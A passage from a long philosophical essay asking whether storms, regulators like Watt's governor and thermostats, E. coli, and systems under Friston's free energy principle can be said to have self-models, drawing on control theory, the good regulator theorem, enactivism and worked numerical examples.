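The computer scientist Scott Aaronson adds a different test in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Suppose someone claims a waterfall can play chess and offers a way to translate chess positions into states of the water and back. If a computer could find good moves just as efficiently without the waterfall, the translation is doing all the computation needed to find them.

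Cardona and colleagues point out that merely sliding a sequence past a window would seem to be universal computation if the starting sequence could be anything. One could write a 0 for every step at which a machine is still running and a 1 for every step after it halts, then slide the sequence along and wait for a 1. But writing that sequence requires already knowing whether and when the machine halts. Their own construction therefore uses only starting points that one can work out from the machine and its input without first running the program.

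Suppose someone claims the swirls at the top of a hurricane encode an estimate of its wind speed, and produces a code book for reading them. Chalmers's standard requires that the same book give a lower figure for a storm with slower winds, and that the parts of the storm that supposedly carry the estimate affect one another as the program requires. Aaronson's standard concerns how the book was written. If its author had to measure the wind to fill in each entry, the book supplies the estimate and the swirls contribute nothing to it.

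These objections would not rule out every interpretation of a storm. Forecasters can estimate a hurricane's top winds from its central pressure with a fairly simple formula that also works for new storms. But it is the forecaster who makes the estimate, and who can get it wrong and correct it. A self-model has to guide the system that contains it, and a code that only an outsider can read does not guide the storm.

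### Whose self-model would it be?

The case is harder if a fluid runs a self-modelling program. If a flow like Cardona's simulated the four-legged robot that works out its own shape, some digits of a particle's position would record the length of a simulated leg. Moving the particle so that only those digits changed might make the simulated robot choose a different way to walk. By the definition used for any other system, there would be a self-model and something using it.

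The digits represent a leg, not the fluid, and they include no estimate of the fluid's speed or the shape of its path. They influence which gait the program selects, but the flow is steady, so it stays the same whichever gait that is.

Another reason not to attribute the self-model to the fluid is that the fluid runs many programs at once. An ideal fluid fills the whole disc, and every program has a starting point somewhere in it. Particles at all of these points move together, so the same flow runs a robot program with the right leg length in its self-model, another with the wrong length, and a program that only adds numbers. It makes little sense to ask which of them contains the fluid's model of itself. The self-model belongs to a particular running program, meaning the particle's path through the flow rather than the written code, which guides nothing unless it is run.

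A fluid could be part of a system with a self-model. Suppose a program running on the fluid kept an estimate of the fluid's temperature, corrected it with a thermometer, predicted what would happen with a valve open or shut, and set the valve accordingly. The estimate would then represent the machine using it, much as a laptop's battery estimate does. Wolfram is right that being made of fluid is no obstacle. A self-model depends on how the parts are connected, and nobody has found connections like these in a storm.

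### Wolfram's "step down"

Wolfram has since changed his mind about consciousness. In *What Is Consciousness?* (2021), he recalls assuming it was a feature of sophisticated computation, and therefore common in nature. He now describes it as a kind of "step down" from computation in general. The brain's billions of neurons work in parallel, but the brain combines their activity into one coherent, sequential thread of experience. On this view, consciousness depends on simplifying what happens, using only a limited amount of computation. Wolfram still considers the weather as computationally sophisticated as a brain, but its activity is spread out, and he sees nothing in it that would define such a thread.

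This change of view concerns experience and leaves the Principle of Computational Equivalence in place. Wolfram says less about self-models. He says that universal computation makes self-awareness seem almost inevitable, because a universal computer can be made to emulate any system, even itself. But a computer that can be made to emulate itself isn't necessarily doing so. He adds that a mind perceives the world by making models, and makes another when it thinks about itself. This comes closer to an explanation, but it assumes a system that already makes models, and universality alone doesn't provide one.

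Running a program one step at a time is not enough for a self-model either. Each particle in Cardona's flow does this whether its program plans how a robot should walk or adds two and two.

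## The thermostat and the steam-engine governor

Unlike a storm, a household thermostat has a sensor and something that acts on the sensor's reading. An old-fashioned one uses a strip made of two metals that expand by different amounts. As the room cools, the strip bends until it closes a switch and turns on the heating. As the room warms, it bends back and opens the switch.

A thermostat is a regulator, something that keeps a quantity close to a target despite disturbances. Some cyberneticians have argued that nothing can regulate well without a model. If they were right, and the model had to be of the regulator itself, even a thermostat would have a self-model.

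### Watt's governor

The flywheel of a steam engine slows down when the machinery it drives gets harder to turn, and speeds up when the machinery gets easier to turn. To keep the speed constant, James Watt adapted a device that millers already used in windmills. The philosopher William Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, describes how this governor works:

1. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle, which goes faster when the flywheel does.
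2. Two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hang from the spindle. The faster it turns, the higher the balls swing.
3. A linkage joins the arms to the steam valve, so that rising arms close the valve and falling arms open it.
4. Less steam slows the flywheel, and more steam speeds it up.

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor to argue that minds might work without representations. He compared it with an imaginary computerized governor, which would repeatedly measure the flywheel's speed, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate how far to move the valve, and move it. The computerized governor would need internal numbers for speed and pressure, while Watt's does the same job without numbers or a sequence of steps.

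The obvious objection is that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. Van Gelder answers that engineers explain the governor well without mentioning representations. Bechtel replies that they rely on one without using the word, since anyone explaining the device to a beginner would start with how the arms register the speed. A flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that could.

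Van Gelder also argued that the arms don't correlate properly with the speed, because they lag behind it whenever it changes. But a representation can be wrong, as it often is when it lags. Bechtel borrows Ruth Millikan's example of a radiation alarm that has only ever given false alarms. It still represents radiation leaks, because detecting them is its function.

Van Gelder thought his deepest argument was that the arms and the engine continuously determine each other's behaviour, a relationship he considered too subtle for the idea of representation to capture. It is hard to see why this mutual influence would rule out representation. A speedometer represents a car's speed even though it also affects that speed whenever the driver looks at it and brakes.

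Bechtel's argument is the stronger one. If someone lifted the arms with a stick while the engine was running too slowly, the valve would close and the engine would slow down further. The arms would misrepresent the engine's speed, and the valve would respond to that error. No part of a hurricane can misrepresent something in this way.

Whether the arms are a self-model depends on what counts as the system. The governor alone registers the speed of something else, the flywheel. If the engine and governor count as one machine, the arms represent that machine's own speed. Their angle can misrepresent the speed, but changes in speed correct it, and the valve responds to it. The machine then has a very small self-model. But the linkage allows only one valve opening for each angle of the arms, and nothing in the machine represents what would happen at a different opening. Like the laptop that shuts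 down at two per cent, the engine follows a rule without choosing between possible actions.

### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) makes a much more general claim about regulators. It considers a system in some state S, a regulator that takes an action R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. The regulator sees S exactly, and its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy minimizes the Shannon entropy of Z, which makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Kolchinsky and Wolpert applied the same measure to hurricanes and birds.

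Suppose that half of all days are cold and half are warm. On cold days the regulator always brings a room to 20°C, and on warm days it can bring the room to either 20°C or 22°C. If it chooses at random on warm days, the room is at 20°C three quarters of the time and the entropy of its temperature is about 0.81 bits. If it always chooses 20°C, the entropy is zero. In general, a regulator that chooses randomly between actions with different outcomes could lower the entropy by always choosing one of them. It could still choose randomly between actions with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count this as unnecessary complexity. Without any random choice, the regulator's action is a fixed function of the system's state, R = f(S).

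This is all that "model" means in the theorem. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator could copy its input and still qualify as a model. Alfred Harwood, in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that a good regulator might even do the same thing whatever its input. For example, if a deep cellar stays at 12°C in all weather, the best heater may be one that never comes on, and this definition would still count it as a model of the weather.

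The theorem also leaves out much of what regulators do. A commenter on Harwood's post objects that low entropy has nothing to do with hitting a target, so a room stuck at 50°C would count as perfectly regulated. The commenter adds that the theorem's regulator never senses the outcome. Thermostats and governors work by sensing what they control, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Wentworth strengthens the theorem by letting the regulator see only some evidence X about the system, such as a thermometer reading, and by replacing predictability with expected utility, the average value of the outcomes. The best regulator, if it has no needless complexity, then acts as if it had worked out the probability of each state given the evidence, P(S | X), and ignored everything else. Harwood proves a similar result for entropy. But he points out that these theorems are about behaviour, so they do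 not show that the regulator has any particular internal structure.

The second stage does concern internal structure. Imagine a caretaker who inspects a building in the morning, writes a note, and finds out in the afternoon which of many jobs to do. The note has to contain whatever might matter for any of the jobs. Wentworth proves that it must encode exactly P(S | X), the probabilities of the building's possible conditions, if four requirements hold:

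- The caretaker makes the best possible decisions.
- Some of the information arrives early, so it has to be stored.
- The note contains as little information as the decisions allow.
- The possible jobs vary enough that any difference in the probabilities would change the right decision on at least one of them.

The note is a model in a much more ordinary sense. But Watt's governor doesn't need one, because it always has the same job and can respond to the speed as it changes.

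### How a controller can model a load

Control engineers have a narrower result with a more substantial notion of a model. B. A. Francis and W. M. Wonham set out this internal model principle in 1976. Suppose that y is how far a machine is from its target, d is a steady load that pushes it away, and u is the controller's correction:

y = u + d

A proportional controller pushes back in proportion to the error, so u = −Ky for some fixed number K. Substituting this into the first equation gives y = −Ky + d, and therefore

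y = d/(1 + K)

With a load of 10 and K = 4, the error is 10/5 = 2 and the correction is −8. The error can't disappear, because this kind of controller makes a correction only when there is an error. Watt's governor has the same weakness. A heavier load requires the valve to stay further open, so the arms must hang lower, and they hang lower only if the engine runs more slowly.

In the equation, a larger K shrinks the error, and K = 99 would reduce it to 0.1, but real machines take time to respond. In *On Governors* (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell warned that if a governor's power keeps increasing, there usually comes a point where a disturbance no longer dies away but becomes an increasingly violent "oscillating and jerking motion".

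An integral controller removes the error by adding up past errors. Suppose that at each step it subtracts half the current error from its stored correction:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction u | 0 | −5 | −7.5 | −8.75 | −9.375 |
| Error y | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

The correction approaches −10 and the error approaches zero. The controller then keeps pushing with a force of −10 even though there is no error, because it has stored that number.

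The stored number models the load in a fairly strong sense. It is wrong at first, and the errors correct it until it settles at the size of the load with the sign reversed. It also behaves over time as a steady load does, staying the same from one step to the next when there is no error.

The design therefore builds in the assumption that the load is steady. If the load grew by 1 at every step, this controller would settle into a permanent error of 2. Removing that error takes a second integrator, which in effect stores how fast the load is growing. Cancelling a load that rises and falls in a regular wave takes a part that can oscillate at the same frequency. The internal model principle generalizes these cases. Under suitable assumptions, a controller that completely cancels a class of disturbances must contain a model of the process that generates them.

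### The regulator is missing from its own model

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, find that some of these assumptions are strong. One is that the controller stops reacting to the machine once the machine is on target, which is false of any controller that must keep correcting for noise. Another, which they consider hard to justify in practice, is that in the long run each state of the environment occurs with only one state of the whole system.

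Without the second assumption they still get a theorem, but in it the controller models the environment, the machine it regulates and itself. This doesn't show that every such controller has a self-model, because they count any simplified copy that changes in step with the original as a model. The controller copies the whole system by being one part of it, so it matches itself just as the planets match themselves, and that match couldn't be wrong.

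Baltieri and colleagues also show that a controller satisfying the principle can be interpreted as having beliefs and updating them by a simplified version of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given evidence. The simplified version records only which states are possible. It is an odd case of Bayesian reasoning because the controller's inputs never affect its beliefs. For example, an integral controller that has reached its target gets only the readings that its stored value already implies.

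Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version with weaker assumptions, which does apply to thermostats. Take a simple thermostat with two states, heating and resting. The room warms by one degree per step during heating and cools by one degree per step during resting. The thermostat switches to resting when it reads 21°C and to heating when it reads 19°C. Once the cycle has started, only four combinations ever occur:

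- heating at 19°C
- heating at 20°C
- resting at 21°C
- resting at 20°C

An observer can therefore interpret the heating state as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20°C, and the resting state as the belief that it is at 20 or 21°C. These beliefs change as a reasoner's would, except that the thermostat's state doesn't retain all the information in its readings. If the thermostat is heating and reads 20°C, a perfect reasoner would know the exact temperature, but the heating state still only narrows it to 19 or 20°C.

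Virgo and colleagues prove that any device that keeps itself and its surroundings within acceptable limits can be interpreted this way. They accept that the model may be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open, but it has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. A detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, is at the other extreme.

The theorem also covers systems that regulate themselves, such as an animal that keeps its body temperature steady, but the model it provides is still a model of the animal's environment. Conant and Ashby concluded that the brain must form models of its environment, and later theorems about very capable AI agents also concern models of the agent's world. None of these results shows that a regulator must have a model of itself.

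An integral controller may still store some information about its own machine. If the valve leaks, the stored correction grows to make up for the leak, just as it would for a heavier load. But the correction is a single number, so it doesn't separate the effect of the leak from that of the load.

### Beliefs and decisions that observers attribute

Virgo and colleagues emphasize that an observer has to decide where the device ends, what it is trying to do and how. Their approach draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. People do this when they expect a chess program to protect its queen. Taking the stance is a choice, but Dennett argues that the patterns that make it work are real.

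Even Watt's governor can be described in these terms. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) reinterprets it using active inference, a theory on which organisms act partly to make their own predictions come true. The description may be consistent, but it is much less useful for a governor than for a chess program, because we can already predict what the valve will do from the angle of the arms. Ismael replies to Dennett that a system that steers by a central model of itself really does work differently from one that doesn't, whichever stance we take.

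In *Self-organization in complex systems as decision making*, Yukalov and Sornette (2014) claim that self-organization is formally equivalent to decision making. They describe self-organization as evaluating the probabilities of a system's states to find the most stable one, and decision making as evaluating the probabilities of prospects to find the most preferable one.

Imagine a ball in a shaken tray with a deep hollow and a shallow one. In the simplest physical case, the probability of each state is

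p ∝ e^(−βF)

where F is the state's free energy, which is lower for more stable states, and β is smaller when the shaking is stronger. If βF is 1.1 lower for the deep hollow, the ball is about three times as likely to be there. Yukalov and Sornette define one state as preferred to another exactly when it is more probable, so the ball prefers the deep hollow. By the same definition, a loaded die prefers to land on six.

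The same mathematics may well describe both tumbling balls and human choices, but two systems can obey the same equation without sharing every property. A pendulum and an electrical circuit can do so, though only the pendulum swings. The sailor has an estimate of the danger on each course, and a false report about her hull can change that estimate without changing the danger. The ball has some probability of ending up in each hollow, but it contains no estimate of those probabilities. The physicist is the one who evaluates them. Yukalov and Sornette write that the system behaves "as if" it evaluated probabilities, and that an observer ascribes this reasoning to it. Their equations don't support their other claim, that the complex system possesses intention and will.

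### When an interpretation has to fit

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) propose a limit on what observers can read into a system. In their framework, an interpretation assigns each internal state of a machine a belief, which is a probability for each value of some hidden variable. It also includes a model of how that variable produces the machine's inputs. The interpretation is consistent only if, whenever an input changes the machine's state, the belief assigned to the new state is the one Bayes' rule requires.

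One of their examples is a machine that receives two kinds of input, which we can call heads and tails, and stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. We can interpret it as working out which of two coins somebody is tossing. Suppose that one coin lands heads two times in three and the other lands tails two times in three. If they start out equally likely, then when the stored number is n,

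P(first coin)/P(second coin) = 2ⁿ

A stored 3 means the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the first coin. Another head raises the stored number to 4 and the odds to 16 to 1, as Bayes' rule requires. If the machine reset itself to 0 after every tenth toss, this interpretation would fail. The interpretation must hold for every state and every input, which rules out the trick Putnam used to read a program into a single run of a storm.

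It allows more than one interpretation, though. We could equally suppose that one coin lands heads three times in four and the other one time in four. The odds are then 3ⁿ, and a stored 3 means 27 to 1. The machine works the same way on either interpretation, so we can't use its workings to choose between them. The beliefs can also be consistent but false, since the real coin might be fair.

Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which there is nothing to be uncertain about, and many machines have only that one. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor show that a machine with finitely many states can have a non-trivial interpretation only if some changes of state are impossible. This condition would exclude any finite machine that random jolts could move from any state to any other. It might exclude storms, but it might also exclude brains, which are noisy too. They expect similar conditions to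 exist for approximate reasoning, and those conditions would be more useful for living things.

They also leave open whether facts outside the machine, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected, could favour one interpretation. Bechtel uses such a fact when he points out why Watt added the arms.

What the stored number represents also depends on where the inputs come from. The same counting machine could be part of a robot, and register heads when a wheel grips the ground and tails when it slips. The number could then represent whether the robot's tyres were good or worn. It would be about the robot, although the counter itself had not changed. To use the number as a self-model, the robot would also need a process that compared a steep route with a flat one and used the number to choose between them.

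## The living cell, between the storm and the animal

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* uses chemistry to keep a short record of its recent inputs, much like the counting machine does with heads and tails, and it uses that record to swim towards food. It also builds and repairs itself, which no thermostat or governor does. Some biologists and philosophers think this ability matters more than any model, and that the important line is between living things and everything else.

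### How E. coli finds food

An E. coli cell is about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It swims by rotating several thin filaments called flagella. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When some of the motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot, ending up pointing in a new, largely random direction. Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked single cells under a microscope in 1972 and found that runs lasted about 0.9 seconds on average and tumbles about 0.1 seconds.

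The cell tumbles less often when conditions are improving, so its runs in a good direction last longer. If it swims at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.2 seconds towards food and 0.9 seconds away from it, the cell gains 24 micrometres on each run towards the food and loses 18 on each run away. It therefore drifts towards the food, even though it can't turn towards it and picks its directions almost at random.

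To tell whether conditions are improving, the cell needs a memory. Segall, Block and Berg showed in 1986 that it responds to the difference between the concentration over the past second and the concentration over the three seconds before that. The mechanism works like this:

1. Receptors on the cell's surface bind food molecules. The more they bind, the less they activate an enzyme inside the cell.
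2. That enzyme switches on a small protein, which drifts to the motors and makes them reverse. More food therefore means fewer tumbles.
3. Other enzymes slowly attach chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors. The tags make the receptors more active again, so after a while the cell tumbles at its usual rate even though there is more food around it.

Because the tags change slowly, they record how much food there was a few seconds ago. Receptor activity depends on both the tags and the food the receptors are binding now, so it reflects the difference between past and present food levels.

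This record can mislead the cell. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland suddenly raised the concentration of an attractive chemical in the liquid around *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*. They mixed the liquid so fast that the concentration was soon the same everywhere. The bacteria hardly tumbled, just as if they were swimming towards food, although no direction was better than any other.

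Three of the five questions get a fairly clear yes. The tags can be out of date, the enzymes bring them back into line with the food supply, and the motors respond to the result. Geneticists have also come close to changing the record alone. Mutants that can't remove the tags tumble almost constantly, and mutants that can't add them hardly tumble at all, even in the same broth. (It is a rough test, because these mutations also stop the cell from updating its record properly.)

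It is harder to say whether any of this represents the cell itself. The tags record the food around the cell, so they are a small world model. The difference between past and present might represent the cell's own progress, since in still water a rise in concentration usually means the cell has moved somewhere better. In Macnab and Koshland's experiment, the signal was correct if it meant that there was more food than before, but not if it meant that the cell was swimming towards food. The cell responds the same way in both cases, so its chemistry doesn't determine which of these the signal means. At most, the cell has a self-model with one entry, for whether it is heading the right way.

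The answer to the fifth question is no, because nothing in the cell represents what would happen if it ran or if it tumbled. Its record covers about the past four seconds. Natural selection has fitted the cell's rule to the consequences, much as an engineer did for the laptop that shuts down at two per cent battery.

### Drawing the line at life

The philosopher Mark Bickhard compares a bacterium with a candle flame. The flame's heat melts and vaporizes the wax that feeds it, and sets up a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries off waste. The flame thus helps keep itself going, but it can't switch to doing something else when the wax runs out. A bacterium keeps swimming while conditions improve and tumbles when they get worse, and this switching tends to keep it alive. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance.

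He also finds the beginnings of representation in it. When the bacterium keeps swimming, it in effect presupposes that this will help, and that presupposition can be false. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that E. coli also swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food.

A hurricane is like the flame in this respect. It simply weakens over cold water, and no known mechanism for replacing its eyewall depends on a signal that the old one is failing.

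Another group of biologists and philosophers looks at how living things make their own parts. In *Between pebbles and organisms*, Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021) describe a cell as three processes. Its metabolism produces a membrane, the membrane allows control over what goes in and out, and that exchange supplies the metabolism. Each process enables at least one other and depends on at least one other, which is called operational closure. The processes are also precarious, meaning that each would run down without the others. By contrast, a river rolls a pebble along and other stones wear it smooth, but neither process keeps the river flowing.

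This definition seems to include hurricanes, a case van Es and Kirchhoff don't test. A hurricane's winds evaporate seawater, the moist air rises and keeps the pressure at the centre low, and the low pressure drives the winds. Each process in the loop enables the next, and each would run down without the others.

Maël Montévil, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio have a stricter version, called closure of constraints. A constraint shapes a process without being changed by it while the process lasts. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and comes out of it intact. In a living thing, each constraint depends on others to produce or repair it, and helps to produce or repair others. A cell's enzymes wear out, and the cell uses other enzymes to make new ones.

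Moreno and Mossio treat storms and flames as simpler cases, in which a single large-scale pattern maintains itself by shaping the matter that flows through it. A hurricane's eyewall and its low pressure are both features of the same moving air, and neither would last outside the storm. An enzyme, by contrast, is a separate thing that still works in a test tube. The difference is real, but it depends partly on how we count constraints, since someone could count the eyewall and the low pressure as two constraints that maintain each other.

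Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set out three conditions for agency in *Defining Agency* (2009):

- **Individuality:** the system makes itself distinct from its surroundings by its own activity.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is a source of its own activity, and at least sometimes adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** the adjustments can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself, such as staying alive.

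A bacterium meets all three, since it builds its own membrane, powers its own flagella, and can starve if it swims the wrong way. A hurricane has no process that produces a boundary, so meteorologists have to decide where it ends. It affects the sea and the air around it, but doesn't adjust these effects to suit its condition. When it breaks up over land, it hasn't failed, because it wasn't regulating itself by any standard.

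### A self without a self-model

Di Paolo and Barandiaran belong to the enactive school, which holds that living things bring about a meaningful world through what they do, instead of building an inner picture of one. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, in *Laying down a forking path*, trace the school back to the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. Maturana and Varela held that a living system continually regenerates the network of processes that produces it, and so sets itself apart from its surroundings. They called this autopoiesis. A crystal forms by itself and lasts, but it isn't autopoietic, because it doesn't go on producing itself once it has formed.

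On this view, a bacterium is already a self. Its activity determines what belongs to it and makes some things good for it and others bad. This doesn't require any part of the bacterium to represent the whole. If a self-model evolves later, it describes a self that already existed.

The enactive account may well be right about what makes something an individual with interests, but that is a different question from whether a system uses a model of itself. The four-legged robot that works out its own shape is not alive. It has no metabolism and doesn't make its own legs or motors, but it has a self-model that can be wrong, and it uses that model to choose how to walk. E. coli meets the enactive conditions but has at most a trace of a self-model. So being alive is neither necessary nor sufficient for using one. Being a self in the enactive sense also doesn't settle whether a bacterium has a sense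 of self, which would require experience.

Some laboratory evidence also counts against a sharp line between living and nonliving things. Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon (2015), in *End-directed evolution and the emergence of energy-seeking behavior in a complex system*, applied a voltage to metal beads in a thick liquid. The beads joined into a branching tree that wriggled like a worm. The tree moved to places where it received more energy, avoided conditions that reduced its supply, and repaired itself after damage. Kondepudi and colleagues describe it as developing towards states that dissipate energy faster.

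If anything that seeks energy and heals has a purpose, then the beads have one, which is a problem for anyone who wants to identify purpose by watching behaviour. But electrical forces and the flow of the liquid move the beads, and the experiment gives no reason to think that the tree they form keeps a record of how much energy it received a few seconds ago. Biologists can identify the tags that hold such a record in the bacterium, and can breed cells in which the record is faulty.

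### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle makes life look less special. In its most general form, it holds that anything that persists can be described as inferring what its surroundings are like.

Friston's argument in *Am I Self-Conscious?* (2018) starts from what it takes to persist. He compares a drop of oil in water with a drop of ink. The oil drop keeps about the same diameter, whereas the ink soon spreads until there is no drop left. A lasting thing keeps returning to a small set of states, so those states are probable for it and others are improbable. Friston calls the improbability of a state its surprise, measured as −log p, where p is the state's probability. A fish on a beach is in a high-surprise state, whatever it feels. So a thing that lasts must keep its surprise low on average.

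The principle also needs a way to separate the thing from its surroundings. A Markov blanket is a set of variables b which, once known, makes the inside x statistically independent of the outside y:

p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) p(y | b)

Suppose x is whether a protein in a bacterium is active, y is whether the water outside is rich in food, and b is whether a receptor on the surface is occupied. When the receptor is occupied, the water is rich with probability 0.75 and the protein is active with probability 0.2. If the receptor is a Markov blanket, the probability of both in that case is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. Once we know the receptor is occupied, we learn nothing more about the water by finding out whether the protein is active.

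Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. For each state of the blanket, there is a typical state inside and a typical state outside. An observer can therefore pair them up and treat the inside as holding a belief q(y) about the outside. Free energy measures how bad this belief is, added to the surprise of the blanket's state:

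F = −log p(b) + D(q(y) ‖ p(y | b))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the belief matches the correct probabilities and positive otherwise. In the example, if an occupied receptor has probability 0.6, its surprise is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. If the inside represents rich and poor water as equally likely, D is about 0.14 and F is about 0.65. If it gives rich water the correct probability of 0.75, D is zero and F falls to about 0.51. Lowering F by changing the belief amounts to inference. The system can also act on the world to make its inputs less surprising, which is active inference.

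Friston claims that a persisting system with a Markov blanket behaves as if it were lowering F. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) calls the principle almost tautological and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't tell anyone how to throw a ball. The principle itself can't be false, though a given real thing may not meet its conditions.

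### Pebbles, membranes and flames

If the principle applies to everything that lasts, it applies to pebbles. Van Es and Kirchhoff treat the minerals inside a pebble as its internal states, the effects of heat and pressure on its surface as its sensory states, and the heat it gives off as part of its active states. By the principle, the pebble then looks as if it is inferring its surroundings. This form of the principle doesn't distinguish a rock from a bird that hides food, though Kolchinsky and Wolpert's swap test ranks the bird higher.

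One reply is that living things pass through a much greater variety of internal states than pebbles do. But this is a difference of degree, and van Es and Kirchhoff point out that a whole shingle beach also has a great many states. A big enough beach might match a bacterium. They prefer to add operational closure as a requirement, which would exclude the beach. That requirement, rather than the free energy principle, then picks out living things.

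Researchers also disagree about what a Markov blanket is. Some of Friston's supporters identify a cell's blanket with its membrane. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, reply that the idea began as a statistical tool. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced it to simplify calculations about networks of variables. Any variable in such a network has a blanket, and choosing a different variable gives a different blanket. We have to decide what counts as inside before we can find the blanket, so we can't use it to determine where an organism ends.

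Friston's best-known example is a computer simulation of particles in a "primordial soup", some of which end up surrounding others like a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues note that the analysis labels the eight most densely connected particles internal. It also counts only the electrochemical influences between particles, leaving out the simulation's other forces without a stated reason. The apparent membrane depends partly on these choices.

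Di Paolo and colleagues add that a real membrane isn't a statistical barrier, because radiation and gravity act directly on the inside of a cell and viruses get in. The cell also produces its membrane, along with a molecular immune system that destroys viral genes. The membrane is part of the living network, whereas a Markov blanket may only be assumed to exist.

Candle flames raise the same problem as pebbles, and they are more like organisms because they need a constant supply of energy. Di Paolo and colleagues discuss the worry that Friston's argument would imply that a flame has a mind. They think the flow of heat and gas explains a flame's steady shape more simply than inference does. That seems right, and it holds for a hurricane too. Emanuel's formula already gives the speed of the storm's winds, and calling those winds a belief about the sea adds nothing to it.

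### When sensing breaks the blanket

The mathematics also covers fewer systems than the general claim suggests. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied some of the simplest systems to which the principle might apply, linear systems with noise. They found that a Markov blanket doesn't generally follow when the inside and outside affect each other only through sensors and actions, because correlations build up over time that the sensors don't account for.

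A small example of this kind of system shows why. Let y be the amount of food outside a bacterium, b the reading of its receptors and x its memory of past readings, all measured as differences from their averages:

dy/dt = −y + noise

db/dt = −b + 2y + noise

dx/dt = −x + 2b + noise

The food affects the receptors and the receptors affect the memory, with no direct link between food and memory. If the noise is equally strong in each equation and we measure the food in units that give it a variance of 1, the long-run variance of b is 3. The covariances, which measure how far two quantities vary together, are 1 for x and y, 1 for y and b, and 4 for b and x. In a system like this, b is a Markov blanket only if

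cov(x, y) · var(b) = cov(x, b) · cov(b, y)

The left side is 1 × 3 = 3 and the right side is 4 × 1 = 4, so b is not a blanket. For any given reading, a lower memory means the reading has probably been rising, which is evidence of more food outside. The memory therefore adds information about the food that the present reading lacks. E. coli relies on this extra information when it compares the present with the past.

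The calculations in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* show that blankets can hold approximately if all the influences are very weak, or exactly if the influences are perfectly symmetrical. But sensing is usually lopsided, because food affects a receptor far more than the receptor affects the food. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that these conditions exclude many structures common in living things.

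They also find a problem in the step from blankets to behaviour, because the principle averages over all the histories that could have led to the blanket's present state. Two bacteria can have equally full receptors even though one has been swimming towards food and the other away from it. The first will probably keep running and the second is more likely to tumble, so an average over both is a poor guide to what either will do.

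Friston's supporters have replied on both points. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, show that the lack of a direct link does give a blanket if certain circulating flows, which keep a system away from equilibrium, don't cross between two groups of states: the inside and active states, and the outside and sensory states. They suggest that this may be common in large systems whose parts affect only their neighbours, but leave it to future work to check. The three equations above don't meet the condition, because the receptors' one-way influence on the memory creates a crossing flow. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that much of the criticism is mathematically correct, but denies that it is fatal. He conjectures that a version about whole paths through time, instead of states at one moment, will avoid these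 problems. That version would suit a bacterium better, because its memory is about the path, but it wouldn't solve the problem of the pebble.

### Friston's answer

Friston doesn't think that everything the principle covers has a mind. In *Am I Self-Conscious?* he contrasts a virus with a vegan. He is willing to say that both infer their surroundings, because both persist, but the virus only responds to what is happening now, while the vegan can consider the consequences of different actions. Friston proposes that mind begins with "temporal thickness or counterfactual depth", by which he means inference about the consequences of one's own possible actions.

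He reasons that the results of an action come after it, so a system can infer them only if it has a model of the future. Many futures are possible, depending on what the system does, and it selects among them by choosing the action with the lowest expected surprise. A system with a thick model makes this selection internally, among futures that haven't happened, whereas evolution tries out alternatives by producing many organisms, some of which die.

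This criterion is close to the fifth question, about whether a self-model covers what would happen to the system under each option. E. coli doesn't meet it because its memory is only about the past, and the hurricane and the pebble don't meet it either. Later active-inference theories of the human self build on the same idea. The criterion is a much more useful dividing line than the free energy principle, and someone could accept it while rejecting the principle.

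Friston also makes the stronger claim that consciousness is this kind of inference. He points out that people who lose consciousness respond only by reflex, if at all, and that doctors look for awareness in unresponsive patients by asking them to imagine playing tennis. This suggests that consciousness and the ability to imagine actions tend to go together in humans, but it doesn't show that anything able to compare possible actions is conscious.

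Comparing possible actions doesn't require much of a self-model either. A chess program works out what could follow from each of its moves, then picks one. It has to represent which pieces are its own, but not how skilled it is or what computer it runs on. The program has no life to lose, but it can look many moves ahead, which E. coli can't do at all.

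## The ship that steers by a map, and the ant colony that has none

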